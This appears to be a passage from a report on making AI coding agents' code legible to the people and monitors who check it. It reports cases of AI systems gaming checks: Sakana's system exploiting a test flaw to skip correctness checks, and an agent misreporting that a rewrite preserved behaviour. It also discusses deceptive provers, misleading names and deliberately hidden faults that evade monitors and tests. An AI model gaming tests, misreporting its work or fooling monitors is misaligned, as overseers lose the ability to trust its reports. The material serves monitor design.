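Two related papers from the University of Texas at Dallas provide the closest comparison of human and model readers. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested 50 computer science students for *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, and Le and colleagues then gave the same functions to seven language models.

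The researchers chose 20 functions from a public set of programming exercises, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, all under 15 lines long. They prepared five versions of each function, all of which gave the same output. The first was the original with a neutral function name. The second had meaningless variable names, and the third had misleading ones drawn at random from real code on another subject. The fourth had altered control flow, using techniques such as flattening, and the fifth combined altered control flow with meaningless names.

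Each student had 75 minutes to predict the output of 12 functions, with pencil and paper but no computer tools. No student saw two versions of the same function. The models answered under 21 prompts, some asking for a quick answer and others for a line-by-line trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Experienced" means students with at least a year of practice in the relevant language, whom Le and colleagues call experts. The best model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

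| Version | All students | Python | JavaScript | Experienced | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 63.8 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 52.5 | 21.3 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 50.0 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| Altered control flow | 34.1 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Altered control flow and meaningless names | 31.1 | 48.2 | 15.9 | 37.5 | 56.2 |

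The students' results differed sharply between the two languages, which the overall results don't show. Their accuracy in JavaScript fell by almost two-thirds from the original code to the most heavily obfuscated version, but in Python they did better on every obfuscated version than on the original. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged people to guess what the code did, and that without helpful names they had to trace it.

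Chance may explain part of this. Overall, correct answers fell from 53 out of 131 to 37 out of 119. If the answers were independent, a gap of that size would appear about one time in eight even if obfuscation made no difference. The fall in JavaScript, from 29 out of 67 to 10 out of 63, is much too large to dismiss as chance. The researchers also used a different obfuscation tool for each language, so the contrast between languages may be due as much to the tools as to the languages.

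Students predicted the output wrongly more often than not even for the original functions, and poor understanding was only one reason. One function adds up earlier terms of a sequence, and the correct answer for the input 14 is 927. Of the twelve students who saw it with either its original names or misleading ones, one got it right. Finding the answer by hand takes a long calculation, which a monitor can avoid by running the function in a sandbox. Predicting an output also doesn't test whether someone would notice harmful code. The study is therefore better evidence about which changes make code harder to read than about how good reviewers are.

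On most versions, students who answered correctly tended to be quicker than those who answered wrongly, presumably because they understood the code. But when the names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones. Students who answered quickly had probably trusted the names, while those who checked how the program used each variable had a better chance of discovering that the names were wrong. Requiring a person to approve dozens of execution requests an hour encourages quick reading.

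The experienced students scored highest with misleading names, at 55.6%. This result is weak evidence about experts, because only 15 of the students had a year or more of Python, only 11 had that much JavaScript, and a year of study does not make someone an expert. Experience also helped mainly within one language. Students with some Python experience did much better on the Python functions than those with none, but no better on the JavaScript ones. A person who can competently review an agent's Python may therefore be a poor judge of its shell scripts.

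### Where the models went wrong

Misleading names lowered the best model's score by 12 percentage points, more than any other change did, while meaningless names did not lower it. The second-best model, SmolLM3-3B, scored 45.0% on the original code, 44.0% with meaningless names and 34.2% with misleading ones. Its lowest score, 33.0%, was on code that combined altered control flow with meaningless names. The other five models scored below 25% on every version, so obfuscation could not lower their scores by much.

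Misleading names hurt the best model mostly in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python, its accuracy fell from 70% to 65%. The experienced students did better with misleading names, but no model did.

Four of the seven models were trained to reason through a problem before answering. These tended to fail on the same functions as the students, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would mean that the students and the model found exactly the same functions hard. For the other three models, the correlation was close to zero. Le and colleagues regard the agreement as an advantage because a developer can more easily anticipate where such a model will go wrong. The agreement is less helpful when a person and a model are supposed to check each other's work, because a second reader is most useful when it catches what the first one missed.

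A further test measured the accuracy and confidence of nine small models on 50 functions. The models were least accurate when a misleading name was very far from the original meaning and the model was also unusually uncertain around the names. They were right in 21% of those cases, compared with 32% when both problems were slight, and the share of answers that were wrong but confident was 10% rather than 5%. The worst group had only 80 answers, but the researchers' advice still seems sensible. They say that if a program's names look suspicious, a confident explanation of it should not count as evidence that the model has understood it.

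All these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models behind commercial coding agents are much more capable. In the test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1, which was out of date by late 2026, lost only about three points to obfuscation that included a method designed to confuse models. The strongest models of late 2026 could very probably trace a 15-line function correctly whatever its variables were called. But a real program may have thousands of lines, and a monitor that lacks the time or computing power to trace them all has to rely on names to decide where to look. Tests on short functions do not show how well a strong model would do in that situation.

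### Languages that restrict misleading code

A language or its compiler can rule out some kinds of misleading code before anyone has to read it. One kind uses invisible characters. Unicode, the standard for computer text, includes characters that control the direction of writing, because Arabic and Hebrew run right to left. In a program, these characters can make the code on the screen differ from the code the compiler reads.

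Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge drew attention to this problem in 2021. The Rust compiler soon began to reject such characters by default in comments and quoted text, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, added a warning about suspicious uses. Software should do this checking because people can't see invisible characters, however carefully they read. Such checks cause few false alarms, because most programs never need these characters and projects that do can allow them.

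The same principle guides the design of Vyper, a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. According to its documentation, Vyper code should be as readable as possible, misleading code should be as difficult as possible to write, and simplicity for the reader matters more than simplicity for the writer.

Vyper therefore leaves out several features that programmers expect from other languages. For example, a programmer can't change what `+` means, so a reader who sees it knows what it does. Vyper also bans recursion and requires every loop to have a fixed limit, as do Holzmann's rules for safety-critical C. These restrictions help analysis programs as well as human readers. They don't prevent badly chosen names, which no compiler can recognise because it can't tell what the author meant by `searchChars`.

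Readable source code can also mislead a reviewer if the compiler translates it incorrectly. In July 2023, attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from contracts written in Vyper by exploiting a fault in some versions of its compiler. The contracts' source code included a standard protection against the attack, so a reviewer who understood every line would have approved it, but the compiler had translated that protection incorrectly.

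### Which misreadings a rewrite can fix

A legibility rule helps most when code is confusing by accident. Removing a few confusing patterns made people far more likely to work out a whole program correctly, and the JavaScript students lost most of their accuracy when names and structure were disrupted. An agent can fix either problem without changing what the program does, and the monitor can compare the two versions by running them on the same inputs.

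Requiring legible code helps much less with flaws in code the reader already understands. Tidier code alone would not have led the 30 developers who reviewed the web application to find all seven vulnerabilities. They needed to think about how an attacker might exploit the code, and a monitor has to check for that separately.

Underhanded code is written to be readable, so it already meets a legibility rule, and asking for a rewrite does little to expose it. Training a monitor on solutions from a deliberately deceptive author addresses the problem more directly.

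Asking an agent to rewrite its code more clearly could make the problem of misleading names worse. The agent will probably replace short names with descriptive ones, and if it has misunderstood its own program, the new names will pass that misunderstanding on to the reader.

A monitor could guard against misleading names by adapting the design of Avidan and Feitelson's experiment. A tool can replace every variable name with a letter without changing what the program does. The monitor would then describe each version without seeing its description of the other, and look more closely if the two descriptions disagreed. This would be slow for people, since developers who began with letters often took more than twice as long. Working from letters might hinder a model very little, because the best model in the comparison by Le and colleagues was as accurate with meaningless names as with the original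 ones. Misleading names did make that model less accurate.

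## What readable code costs in accuracy, speed and effort

An agent that has to write code others can follow may solve fewer problems, produce slower programs, and need more computing and more attempts. Researchers call this loss of performance a legibility tax. They have measured it directly only in school mathematics, so estimates for code have to rely on less direct evidence.

### How a prover-verifier game works

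The measurements come from a training method called a prover-verifier game. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted it to written solutions to school math problems. A large language model, the prover, writes the solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The same prover model plays two roles, and only the prompt tells it which one to play. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the deceptive (or "sneaky") prover earns it for wrong solutions that do so.

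Each round of training has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. They hold the verifier fixed and train the prover, giving it one of the two roles at random for each problem.

The next verifier then trains on a mix that includes the solutions from that round. It learns to catch the latest deceptive ones, so the next deceptive prover has to produce subtler errors, and the next helpful prover has to write solutions that pass a stricter verifier. Both models start each round from their original state, and only the verifier's training examples change.

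The aim is to achieve both halves of legibility, completeness and soundness, which have exact definitions here. Let *π*(*x*) be the prover's solution to problem *x*. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the verifier fully accepts *z* and 0 if it rejects *z*.

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1.
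- Soundness: for every prover *π*′ from the same family of models and every problem *x*, if *c*(*x*, *π*′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *π*′(*x*)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that if a prover could be any function, the game would settle exactly where the helpful prover is always right and always believed, and no prover from the same family of models can get a wrong solution accepted. Real models only approximate this. The restriction to one family also matters for an execution check, because a monitor that withstands one company's agents might still be fooled by a different model or a human attacker.

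### The tax in school mathematics

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It scored well, but its solutions became largely unintelligible over time. They also grew longer because the prover solved each problem in several ways. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before the training. The decline was largest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

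Training with the game had the opposite effect. Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the game had rewarded it only for satisfying a small model. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct, but still less accurate than those of the prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as about 60% and 80%, so making the solutions checkable lost about a quarter of the correct answers.

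The result depended on the size of the verifier. The method worked when training the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions ended up accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed this. If the same problem occurs with code, a monitor as capable as the agent would be a poor test of whether a person can follow it.

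They also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. With enough training, more than 80% of its answers were wrong. A developer who trained an agent only to get its code past a monitor could have the same kind of problem.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method overstated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible, because the same text had to find the answer and justify it. People often do these separately, working a problem out in rough notes and then writing it up neatly.

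Kim and Lee tested a similar division of labour. They trained one model, the solver, only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. They used a prover-verifier game to train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. A deceptive translator, given the correct answer so that it could avoid it, wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers.

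| Model | Correct on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making solutions legible barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee also loosened the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept every correct solution, but the prover does not always have to be correct. This definition suits code better because an agent can write a clear program that does the wrong thing.

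The comparison with the older method is less reliable. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover may have scored badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. They also used small models from 2023 and 2024. Translation preserved accuracy, and they note that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. But they tested no human readers, and nobody has shown that people find the translations easier to check.

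Neither study involved code. A coding agent can already reason at length before it writes a program, much as the solver did, so its tax may be closer to Kim and Lee's result than to the earlier result. But although it is easy to confirm that two solutions end in the same number, no general method can confirm that two programs always behave alike.

### Fast code that machines have found

Readable code may also run more slowly. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate this with a compact sorting routine of the kind a very capable AI might write, but they did not measure any such code. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, from 2023, is a real example. It builds programs one processor instruction at a time and is rewarded for making them correct and fast. DeepMind used it to find routines for sorting three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly.

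AlphaDev's best-known discovery concerns a step that receives three numbers, A, B and C. The usual version finds the smallest of the three, min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's version saves an instruction by finding only min(A, B), which gives the same result because an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C. On its own, the step looks like a mistake because it ignores C, and a careful monitor might well raise a false alarm.

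DeepMind's engineers translated the routines into C++ and contributed them to a widely used standard library. They reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. A comment in the library's code states the fact a reader needs, that two of the values are already in order. The compiler discards comments, so this explanation doesn't slow the program. Going back to the older routine would make long sorts slightly slower.

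AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the ones that do better in automatic tests. One result was a short formula for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. DeepMind chose the formula over a neural network because it performed better and because engineers could read and debug it.

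AlphaEvolve also sped up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. One became 23% faster on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Another became about 32% faster through changes to a compiler's internal version of the program, which developers rarely edit by hand. It is unclear how much of that gain a more readable version could keep.

Reports of very fast machine-written code also need checking. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. It then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

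The speed lost by using a plain version depends on how much of the program's time the routine takes. If the routine accounts for a share *s* of the running time, and the plain version takes *k* times as long, then

new running time = old running time × (1 + *s*(*k* − 1))

The loop version of the bit counter performs about 13 times as many operations as the mask version. Switching to the loop would add about 1.2% to the running time of a program that spends 0.1% of its time counting bits. A program that spends half its time counting bits would take about seven times as long. Few of the scripts an agent writes and runs once are likely to spend that much time counting bits, so a monitor could require plain code by default and make exceptions where someone has measured a significant slowdown.

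### Tokens spent on layout and names

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so code layout costs money. Pan and colleagues found that models completed code about equally well without its layout, and that removing it cut the tokens in the code the models read by 24.5% on average. In a larger sample of ordinary source files, the saving was 13% to 15% for Java, C# and C++, but only 4% for Python, which needs its indentation to run.

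Models kept writing formatted code even after reading unformatted code. A clear instruction to leave out the formatting shortened GPT-4o's output by 27.2% with no loss of accuracy in Java, C++ and C#. With the same approach, Gemini 1.5 often removed characters that the language requires, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

Removing the layout from a 1,000-token program would save about a quarter of a cent at the GPT-4o price Pan and colleagues quote, $10 per million output tokens. The agent doesn't have to write the layout, because a tool they built can add or remove it in an average of 76 milliseconds.

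No tool can reliably restore good names, so the agent has to choose them itself. But a common English word is usually one token, like a single letter, so naming a variable `count` uses no more tokens than naming it `c`.

### What breaks in a rewrite

Asking an agent to reorganise a program takes more work and can break the program. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent rewrite 24,620 short programs from programming competitions to make them easier to maintain. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mid-sized open model, and could not see the tests the researchers used afterwards. It rewrote each program once on its own judgement and once with feedback from CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that penalises features such as long functions and deep nesting.

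| Language | Passed tests, own judgement | Passed tests, with feedback | Passed and scored higher, own judgement | Passed and scored higher, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% | 68.6% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% | 78.7% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

Using its own judgement, the agent made mostly small changes. Renaming variables made up 41% of its changes in Java and 57% in Python. With feedback, it split up long functions much more often, but it used three to five times as many tokens and about twice as many turns. It also created new problems. For example, the number of Java functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825.

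For the programs with the lowest initial scores, feedback made a successful rewrite less likely, because more of the new versions failed their tests. If the score reflects legibility, a monitor would be most likely to send these programs back. It may not, since similar scores have been poor predictors of how well people understand code. The study used CodeHealth both to guide the agent and to judge the result, and one author works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

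More capable agents break fewer programs. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,000 similar Python programs to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only about 5% failed their tests afterwards. This was partly because the agent was cautious, since CodeHealth stayed the same in more than 60% of the programs that passed. The agent also sometimes reported that it had not changed what a program did when it had, so a monitor should test the new version rather than rely on the agent's summary.

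Even if only 5% of rewrites fail, fixing the failures can cost more than the tokens. Suppose each failure takes $20 of a developer's time to fix. A rewrite that costs 5 cents in computing then costs $1.05 on average. In the earlier example, where a rewrite stopped one harmful program in a hundred, the average loss averted was $10. The threshold for requesting a rewrite therefore rises from a 0.5% chance of harm, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 10), to 9.5%, or 1.05 / (1.05 + 10). Flagged programs have only a 4.8% chance of harm, so rewriting them would no longer be worthwhile. Automatic tests that caught most failures would lower the threshold again.

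### When a coding standard adds faults

Enforcing a written standard carries the same risk when people do the rewriting. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2008) studied MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-critical software that began in the car industry. They examined the history of a program that let phones receive television broadcasts. Its developers had not been following the standard, so the code contained many violations.

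About 17% of all lines in the program's history had at some point been part of a fix. For each rule, Boogerd and Moonen checked whether lines that broke it needed fixing more often than that. Nine of the 72 rules they could test predicted fixes significantly better than chance. For 29 of the rules, no line that broke the rule was ever part of a fix.

Edward Adams had estimated in an earlier study that a correction has a 15% chance of introducing a new fault. If that figure applies here, enforcing a rule does more harm than good unless more than 15% of its violations correspond to real faults. Only 11 of the 72 rules met that condition, so full compliance might have made the software less reliable.

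The researchers repeated the work on a larger piece of television software in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009). Ten rules predicted where faults were, but only one of them had done so in the first project. For 15 of 88 rules, releases with more violations had fewer faults. This may be because developers who fix a fault add a comment in a style the standard forbids, so violations rise as faults fall.

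These results are correlations, and MISRA C's rules are meant to improve reliability more than readability. Still, they are a good reason to check which style rules help in a project before giving an agent a long list of them.

Rewriting is riskiest when the code is already known to work. The mask version of the bit counter has passed a test on every possible input, and a new version would need the same testing. The developers who reworked safe eBPF programs to satisfy the verifier took a similar risk. Rewriting a script that an agent wrote a minute ago carries less risk because the script has not yet been shown to work.

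### Whether readable code helps the next agent

Readable code might make up for these drawbacks by being easier to change later, which agents increasingly do. Borg and colleagues found some support for this. All five mid-sized models they tested broke programs less often when the original had a CodeHealth score of at least 9. Qwen3-Coder broke 19% of those programs and 28% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and Claude Code showed no clear difference either. The benefit may therefore shrink as models improve, although the tests of the two Anthropic systems covered fewer programs. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene.

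*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents build on one another's work. The researchers removed the contents of certain functions from real software projects, had an agent write replacements, and kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then made a further change to either the agent's version or the original human code.

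The researchers tested four models on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agents completed fewer tasks when they started from agent code. In three they completed more, and in one they completed the same number. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from about 45% to 32%.

Standard measures such as cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume did not explain the gap. The clearest difference in the code was how it handled bad input and errors. An agent's version might continue without warning, using an empty value, where the human version would have stopped with an error. When the two versions differed in this way, and only one led to a successful change, the odds that it was the human one were 1.83 times as high. Code that hides errors like this can be easy to read, so a legibility rule alone would not remove the problem. A monitor would also have to check what the program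 does when something goes wrong. The study covered only one further change per task and no human maintainers.

Poor understanding of code seems to hold agents back. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated thousands of artificial programs so they could vary one difficulty at a time. Agents had little trouble with long programs when they could use tools such as text search to find what they needed.

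The agents did much worse on a task that required close reading. Each agent received two sections of a program that did nearly the same thing but were written differently, and had to merge the shared parts while keeping the few real differences. Accuracy fell as the sections grew from 5 lines to 200. More than 90% of the merged programs still worked, but the agents often failed to recognise that two lines were equivalent and left both in place. The researchers had disguised the equivalent lines in several ways, and it helped the agents most when the variable names were left unchanged.

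This suggests that consistent names help agents as well as people. The researchers did not test whether more readable code improves agents' work in general.

### How long the code will last

Two of these studies used the same model on the same 5,000 Python programs, so their results can be combined to estimate roughly when a rewrite prevents as many failures as it causes. About 21% of the programs rewritten with CodeHealth feedback failed their tests. Programs that scored well from the start were about 9 percentage points less likely to break when the model changed them. If rewritten code were as safe to change as code that was clear to begin with, which neither study tested, it would take about three later changes to reach that point.

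A program that a company keeps for years will easily reach that number, but a script that an agent runs once and deletes never will. The only benefit of making such a script legible is a better decision at the execution check. In both cases, writing clearly the first time takes the agent less effort because it avoids the risk of a rewrite, so a user who wants legible code should ask for it before the agent starts work.

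## Accepting correct code that no one can read

Some code, like the mask version of the bit counter, is worth running even if few people can follow it. A monitor can accept such code if it has other evidence of what the code does, such as a plainer version of the program, tests or a proof. The monitor can also run the code where it can do little damage. All four approaches leave a person something to read, which is not always shorter than the code.

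### Reading one version and running another

Suppose an agent submits the masks, the monitor objects, and the agent adds the loop as a plain version. The monitor could discard the masks and run the loop, just as it could run a deobfuscated program in place of the original. It then doesn't matter whether the two versions agree, but the user gets somewhat slower code.

The monitor could also read the loop and run the masks. That keeps the speed, but what the monitor learned from the loop applies to the masks only if both programs do the same thing. A model's rewrite may behave differently from the original, so the monitor has to check that the two match.

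To do this, an equivalence checker first turns both programs into formulas. The masks are easy to convert, since each line computes a new value from the previous one. The loop runs at most 32 times on a 32-bit number, so the checker can write it out as 32 copies of its body, each of which does nothing once `n` is 0. It then uses a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula, to search for a 32-bit number that makes the two results different. If the solver proves that there is none, the programs agree on every input. For the copy with the mistyped constant, it would return a counterexample such as 3, where the loop gives 2 and the masks give 0.

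A solver rules out large groups of inputs together instead of trying them one at a time, so it can often handle programs with far too many inputs to test. But it may not reach an answer in time, and a monitor that fails closed would then reject the code. The comparison also covers only what the formulas describe. Two programs could return the same count while one also contacted a server. For a script that handles files and networks, the formulas would have to describe those too, which is much harder.

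Ebner (2026) applied the idea to a whole compiler in *SafeJIT*, a small JavaScript engine. Part of the engine writes new machine code while a program is running. AI agents wrote a second, simpler version of that part in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The agents proved that the simple version produces only safe code, and that the real one writes exactly the same code. Before attempting the second proof, they ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the output byte by byte, which exposed most of the mistakes within seconds.

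### Testing all the inputs or some of them

A 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible values. At a billion values a second, a computer can run the mask version on all of them in about four seconds, so a monitor could repeat Anderson's exhaustive test at every execution check. If the routine passes, and its result depends only on its input, then it is correct for every input.

Each additional bit doubles the number of inputs to test. A 64-bit version of the counter has about 18 billion billion inputs, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 585 years. The author can instead write the 64-bit counter as one line that calls the 32-bit routine on each half of the number and adds the results. Testing the 32-bit routine on every input takes four seconds, and a reviewer can check the added line by reading it.

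Most programs can't be divided so neatly, so their authors test a sample of inputs. If a program gives wrong answers for a share *f* of its inputs, the chance that *k* random tests all miss the fault is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The mistyped mask fails for the quarter of inputs whose last two bits are both 1.

| Inputs with a wrong answer | Missed by 10 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by a billion tests |
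|---|---|---|---|
| One in four (the mistyped mask) | 5.6% | Almost never | Almost never |
| One in a million | 99.999% | 99.9% | Almost never |
| A single 64-bit number | Almost always | Almost always | Almost always |

If a billion random tests all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a billion. A program that takes a 64-bit input could still be wrong on some 55 billion of them. Passing random tests is good evidence against accidental faults that affect many inputs, but the tests would almost certainly miss a fault that somebody has deliberately tied to one value. A billion random tests have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting that value.

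Testers can choose inputs more cleverly than at random, but they also need to know the correct output for each one. For the bit counter, the loop can supply those outputs, so a person has to understand the loop. Without a program like that, somebody has to read the list of expected results. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, warns that an agent that writes a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

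Philipp supervised agents that wrote and proved security software at the German company secunet, and tests against outside sources caught two of the agents' mistakes. One encryption routine passed the published test cases for its smallest key setting but failed those for the larger ones. An agent also swapped two fields when calculating encryption keys. That software passed every proof and appeared to connect normally, but it failed on the first encrypted message it exchanged with OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people.

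### Code that arrives with a proof

A proof can cover all 18 billion billion inputs at once, but somebody has to find it. In 1996 Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, gave that job to the author of the code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the procedure in more detail:

1. Whoever will run the code publishes a safety policy, which lists what a program may do and under what conditions. For example, it may read a memory address only if that address holds data it was given.
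2. The author writes the program and labels each loop with an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop begins another round. The author then produces a proof that the program follows the policy.
3. The receiving computer works out from the code a formula that must be true if the program is to follow the policy.
4. A small program checks that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the code runs with no further safety checks.

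The third step ties the proof to the code, so a valid proof about another program will not fit the formula. If someone alters the code afterwards, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The receiver has to trust the policy and the programs that carry out steps 3 and 4, but not the author, the compiler or the tool that found the proof.

This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Meijer (2026), in the talk *Return of the Theorem*, compares it to Sudoku, where a completed grid is quick to check however long it took to solve. Necula and Lee tried the method on small programs that filter network traffic, written in hand-tuned assembly language. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than ones made safe by other methods. However obscure the code was, the person running it had to understand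 only the policy. The main difficulty was producing the proofs.

### Proofs for programs that Linux refused

The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel must establish a program's safety through its own analysis, and it rejects safe programs when the approximations in that analysis lose information. Sun's *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (November 2025) proposes letting software outside the kernel supply a proof when the verifier's analysis cannot show that a program is safe.

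One of Sun's examples starts with an unknown number. The program shifts it so that every bit becomes a copy of the first, which leaves 0 or −1. It then combines the result with −134 using `&`, which leaves 0 or −134. Next it tests whether the value is negative and, if so, whether it equals −136. The second test can never succeed, because the only possible negative value is −134. But the verifier tracks only a range and some known bits, so it follows the impossible branch, reaches an instruction that reads an empty register, and rejects the program.

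Under the proposal, the verifier instead records the exact calculation and requests a proof that the branch is impossible. A solver outside the kernel finds one, in this case with 715 steps, and the kernel checks each step against a fixed list of rules. An error in the solver's more than 500,000 lines of code could not get an unsafe program accepted, because the kernel relies only on a checker of about 5,000 lines. The largest proofs are around 8 megabytes and take up to about three seconds to check. With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously refused.

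Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, said his reply was not yet a review but asked why Sun's collection held about 1,500 program files when the results covered 512. He also asked what gaps in the verifier the method closed beyond the three Sun had described, since many of the failures looked alike. Sun answered that the collection had 1,588 files before duplicates were removed, and that sorting all the failures by cause was too difficult. Two days later Sun gave more examples in which the verifier loses the relationship between two values, and argued that small improvements to the verifier would not fix them.

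The exchange affects how to interpret the 79% success rate. Sun had produced many of the files by compiling the same source code with different settings, and counted two files as different if the verifier took a different path through them. The 512 files are therefore not all independent programs, and a few shared weaknesses may account for many of the successes. The result still shows that a kernel can use a powerful solver without trusting it.

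*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), from a group at the Technical University of Munich, goes further and describes a kernel that would no longer search for evidence. Each program would come with a certificate containing its loop invariants. For a loop that reads a network packet, the certificate might state how the current position relates to the end of the packet. The kernel would check that this is true when the loop starts, that each round keeps it true, and that it makes every read safe. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VEP*, had already built a similar system in which programmers write the annotations themselves.

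The Munich prototype handles only some eBPF programs. The group considers the safety policy a central design problem, because it has to cover every kernel function a program can call and be updated as those functions change. Someone would have to be able to read and maintain that policy.

### What agents have proved

Models have become much better at producing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test, the best results rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

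In 2026 agents moved on to verifying whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a 6,657-line operating system kernel for teaching. The work took 102 days, exposed 11 bugs in xv6, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to inspect it because a proof checker does. The two researchers planned the overall approach and typed 6,058 prompts.

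Ebner's project needed less human involvement. Agents wrote the JavaScript engine and about 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks, with 182 prompts from one researcher, 68 of them some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" For comparison, Ebner cites about 20 person-years for seL4, a kernel that people verified by hand. The projects are too different for an exact ratio, and SafeJIT's theorem is weaker because it establishes only that the engine never crashes. Philipp estimates that agents cut human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, based on a single comparison between six weeks of a junior developer's work and about six hours of supervision.

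These projects weaken the old objection that proof takes too much work for all but the most critical software. As recently as February 2026, de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* cited a 100,000-line compiler that agents had built in two weeks and nobody had proved correct. But proving most of the code that a coding agent runs would still take more work than is justified. SafeJIT has 75 lines of proof for every line of C, and the xv6 proofs take 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine. Writing a precise specification for a ten-line script that renames some files could take longer than writing the script.

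### What a proof leaves people to read

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification is what the user wanted. This is easy for the bit counter. Its specification is that the result equals the sum of the number's 32 bits, which is about as readable as the loop.

It can also go badly wrong. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published system that has a model write verified Dafny programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of exercises, yet only 5.3% of those stated any condition that the result had to meet, and 1.9% referred to the separate specification. For most of the rest, the verifier had established little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. (A program can state a useful condition without referring to the separate specification,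 so 1.9% is a low estimate of how many proofs meant something.)

Requiring a specification isn't enough if the specification is weak. The researchers give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative result, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass. Their own system always ties the proof to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

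The specification of a large system can be almost as long as the system. Under the main xv6 theorem, if a user types `echo hello world`, the only output can be "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, and similar rules cover other commands. The theorem is simple to describe, but its exact meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting a standard description of the processor that is more than four times as long. Checking those definitions instead of the 6,657 lines of kernel code saves little reading at first, but a person who has understood the theorem can rely on it again after the code changes. The project moved 26 times to a new version of xv6, and agents typically took 35 minutes to redo the proofs.

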